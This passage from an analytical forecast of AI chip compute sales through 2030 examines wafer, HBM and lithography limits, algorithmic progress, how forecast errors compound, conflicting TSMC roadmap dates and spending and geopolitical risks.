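The first case is probably too high for 2030. At its growth rate, AI would need about 105% of all leading-edge wafers that year. If the installed chips became 1.3 to 1.4× more efficient each year, running all the chips sold by the end of 2030 would take 600 to 870 GW of data center capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts 376 GW. The HBM case would take about 200 to 290 GW and the lithography case about 370 to 540 GW.

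The lithography case depends heavily on how many wafers AI can get. If AI could get only 30% of the wafers, sales in 2030 would be about 370 million H100e. If wafer supply grew 1.5× a year from 2027 instead of 1.3×, sales would be about 1,080 million, and lithography would hardly matter before 2030. The faster growth is possible. 聯合新聞網's *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍 將成為比現有N2技術更大的製程節點* ("TSMC's C.C. Wei: A14 customers more active than for 2 nm") reports that TSMC expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double from 2026 to 2027.

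Better lithography machines are unlikely to help much by then. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), TSMC has no plans to use High-NA EUV lithography, which can print finer features than current EUV, on any node through 2029. The financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC intends to adopt it in 2030.

### Arithmetic, bandwidth and algorithms

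The totals in H100e are a poor guide to workloads limited by memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, the memory bandwidth of the world's chips grows 4.1× a year and their computing capacity 3.4×, so the ratio of bandwidth to computing capacity rises by a factor of 1.2 each year. The first and third cases below assume the same yearly increase for new chips.

The HBM case needs a different calculation, which assumes that bandwidth grows with the supply of gigabytes and also doubles once because of HBM4's extra connections.

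The last two columns multiply the arithmetic by four years of algorithmic progress, at 3× and 10× a year.

| 2030 sales relative to 2026 | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Effective compute, 3× a year | Effective compute, 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends hold | 39× | 82× | 3,200× | 390,000× |
| HBM limits | 9.6× | 13× | 780× | 96,000× |
| Lithography limits | 18× | 39× | 1,500× | 180,000× |

An HBM shortage would hurt bandwidth-limited work the most. The gap between the first two cases is about fourfold for arithmetic and sixfold for bandwidth. Long-context work would fare even worse because it also needs memory capacity, which grows only 6.6× in the HBM case.

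If utilization stays the same, it doesn't affect these ratios. Running for a year at 35% of their 16-bit peak, the chips sold in 2030 would deliver between 3.5 × 10³⁰ and 1.4 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The forecast depends far more on the choice of algorithmic rate than on the choice of case. Raising the rate from 3× to 10× a year multiplies the four-year result by 123. Ho's 80% interval is wider, at 2× to 50× a year, and gives a four-year factor between 16 and about 6 million.

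The table doesn't apply these rates to bandwidth, because they come from studies of training compute. An algorithm can save one resource by using more of another. For example, Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache, which greatly reduces memory traffic and so helps when bandwidth is the limit. But Epoch AI calculates that attention then needs three to four times as much arithmetic during generation, which slows work that is limited by arithmetic.

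Falling prices can't be used as the rate of algorithmic progress, because they also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Multiplying those declines by hardware growth would count some gains twice.

### How errors grow

Since growth rates multiply, their errors are easier to add up as logarithms. An error of 0.2 in the natural logarithm of yearly growth means that growth forecast at 2.5× could turn out to be 2.0× or 3.1×. An error of this size is realistic, since the AI 2027 forecast of growth in yearly additions was off by that much in its first year (2.2× instead of 2.7×).

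Over four years, the total error depends on whether the yearly errors are related. If they are independent, some of them cancel:

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{4} = 0.4, \qquad e^{0.4} \approx 1.5.$$

If growth is off by the same amount every year, nothing cancels:

$$0.2 \times 4 = 0.8, \qquad e^{0.8} \approx 2.2.$$

For the 1.29 billion H100e in the first case, the range is about 860 million to 1.9 billion if the errors are independent, and 580 million to 2.9 billion if the error is persistent. If 0.2 is a standard deviation, about a third of outcomes would fall outside each range.

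Errors are more likely to persist here because supply takes years to adjust. A memory maker that builds too little capacity for 2027 can't fix the mistake by 2028 if building a new factory takes longer than that.

Even 0.2 may be too small, because it is reasonable only if 2023 was exceptional. Sales of computing capacity grew about 6× that year and 2.5× in each of the next two, and the standard deviation of the logarithms of these rates is 0.5. Yearly errors that large would give a factor of 2.7 after four years, even if they were independent.

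A confidence interval for past growth is also too narrow to use as a forecast. The 2.7× to 4.1× interval in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* covers uncertainty about how many chips designers had already sold. Using it as the range for future growth would rule out a slowdown to 2.5×.

### When shortages affect several factors

Forecasters who multiply several factors also need to know whether the errors in those factors are correlated. Suppose the number of dies and the speed of each die each have an error of 0.15. The combined error is 0.21 if the errors are independent, 0.30 if they always go in the same direction, and zero if they exactly offset each other.

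Supply limits tend to make these errors correlated. TSMC makes both the wafers and most of the packages for AI chips, so a problem at TSMC could reduce the supply of both. If AI revenue falls short of expectations, buyers may cut orders for chips, memory and power at the same time. Some errors offset each other. When packages are scarce, designers have more reason to put additional compute in each one, so a forecast that overestimates the number of packages may underestimate their speed.

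Uncertainty also lowers the expected total when the smallest of several supplies sets the limit. Suppose that the best estimates of packaging, memory and power would each support sales of 1 billion H100e in 2030, with independent errors of 0.8 in the logarithm. The median total is then about 520 million, because at least one supply usually falls short of its estimate. If all three supplies rose and fell together, the median would stay at 1 billion. A forecaster who uses only the best estimate of each supply will tend to overestimate the total.

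A better forecast of one supply may therefore not improve the forecast of the total. If memory is clearly the tightest supply, the total carries the full error in the memory forecast and none of the error in the packaging forecast.

### Intervals from past technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to base forecast intervals on how well a method would have predicted past data. They collected cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made forecasts from various past dates by extending the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and compared them with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

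Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year, the cost changes by the average rate plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the cost ended up. Shocks therefore accumulate. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the second term is larger.

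Some technologies are noisier than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the size the model predicted for it. With all the errors on one scale, they could test whether the model's intervals were right. The simple version of the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. The intervals fit well after the researchers allowed for shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next.

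The next table applies their formulas to a forecast four years ahead with yearly shocks of 0.2. It assumes the size of the shocks is known, although estimating it from a few years of data would add uncertainty.

| Assumption | Error in the logarithm | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, known trend | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Trend estimated from four yearly changes | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Same, with shocks that carry over | 0.71 | 2.0 |
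| Same error every year | 0.80 | 2.2 |

With so short a record, a realistic interval is therefore close to the one for a persistent error.

The method suits price-performance better than total sales because the researchers tested it only on unit costs. They also found that faster-improving technologies were noisier. That relationship implies yearly shocks of about 0.28 for a trend of 1.4× a year. If the trend is estimated from ten yearly changes, the four-year forecast is a 3.8-fold gain, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.7 to 8.9.

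Several of the method's assumptions are doubtful for the number of AI chips sold. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Their intervals are also symmetric on a logarithmic scale, while a shortage of wafers or memory can only reduce sales. The data on AI chip sales cover only a few years, and Farmer and Lafond's errors were smaller with longer records. They also left out technologies that weren't clearly improving, so their results apply to AI chips only if the chips keep clearly improving.

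The record includes some sudden changes of trend, but the researchers found that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also found that progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted at long horizons, although the evidence for this was weak for forecasts of up to 11 years.

Using Wright's law instead of a trend over time would probably not remove the risk. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two methods' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between their forecasts for AI chips would therefore add little confidence.

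### Causes of failure

Some forecasts fail because they use a proxy that stops tracking the quantity of interest, as node names did. By Epoch AI's figures, using the growth of computing capacity (2.6×) to predict that of agentic inference capacity (4.6×) would have caused an error of 0.57 in the logarithm in a single year, almost three times the 0.2 assumed above. Forecasters can reduce this risk by retesting the proxy with each new generation of chips.

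Another cause is mistaking a one-time gain for a trend. If a forecaster assumed that the 1.6-fold gain in peak compute per gigabyte from the B300 to Rubin would recur every year, the HBM case would give about 1.4 billion H100e in 2030 instead of 317 million. The memory shortage would then seem to disappear.

Company roadmaps also cause errors when forecasters treat them as facts. In 2026, sources disagreed about when TSMC's A16 node would arrive:

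| Date of statement | Source | A16 production |
|---|---|---|
| April | Tom's Hardware, on TSMC's symposium in North America | 2027 |
| May | Chang and Chao, quoting TSMC vice president B.Z. Tien | second half of 2026 |
| August | Taiwan's *Liberty Times* | fourth quarter of 2026 |

TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) also gives 2027 but relies on Tom's Hardware, so it isn't separate evidence. The August date comes from International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process*, which relays the Taiwanese report. Tien's statement is the most direct source for 2026. Both dates could be right if TSMC starts production late in 2026 and reaches high volume in 2027, but a forecaster needs the date when large numbers of finished chips reach customers.

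The disagreement hardly affects the forecast, because A16 raises chip density by at most 10% and not every customer will use it. But longer delays are possible. International Business Times reports that Samsung has moved its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029. New nodes are less likely to arrive earlier than expected. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a node like A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, according to TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) ("C.C. Wei on advanced processes: A14 in 2028, A13 and A12 in 2029"). Any node that matters by 2030 is therefore already in development.

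Errors in capacity plans matter more than most node delays. If packaging capacity grew 60% a year instead of the planned 80%, output would be 21% lower after two years. Plans can also be too low, as TSMC's packaging plan for 2025 was.

Sales also depend on whether AI companies and their investors keep spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending above cash flow has to come from savings, borrowing or outside investors, who will expect AI revenue to pay them back. Demand looked strong at the time. Epoch AI estimated from proxies that the number of tokens processed was growing about 10× a year, roughly three times as fast as inference capacity. But token counts mix cheap and expensive models and don't show how much customers pay.

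If spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level, compute sales would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. At 1.4× a year, they would reach about 127 million H100e in 2030, a tenth of the first case and well below the HBM case. The three cases don't cover this outcome because they assume buyers can pay for everything the factories make.

Export controls mainly affect where chips go. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Stopping all shipments to China would therefore have reduced the world total by less than 10%, even if no other buyer had taken the chips. A forecast for China alone could be wrong by a much larger factor.

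A war, blockade or major earthquake in Taiwan could stop wafer production and packaging at the same time. New construction won't remove this risk soon. Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC plans to build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years.

A forecaster should give the probability of such an event and the likely loss separately, rather than widen the interval around the trend, so that a reader who disagrees about the risk can still use the rest of the forecast. If the chance were 3% a year, it would be about 11% over four years. The median forecast would hardly change, but in that 11% of cases sales could fall by more than half.
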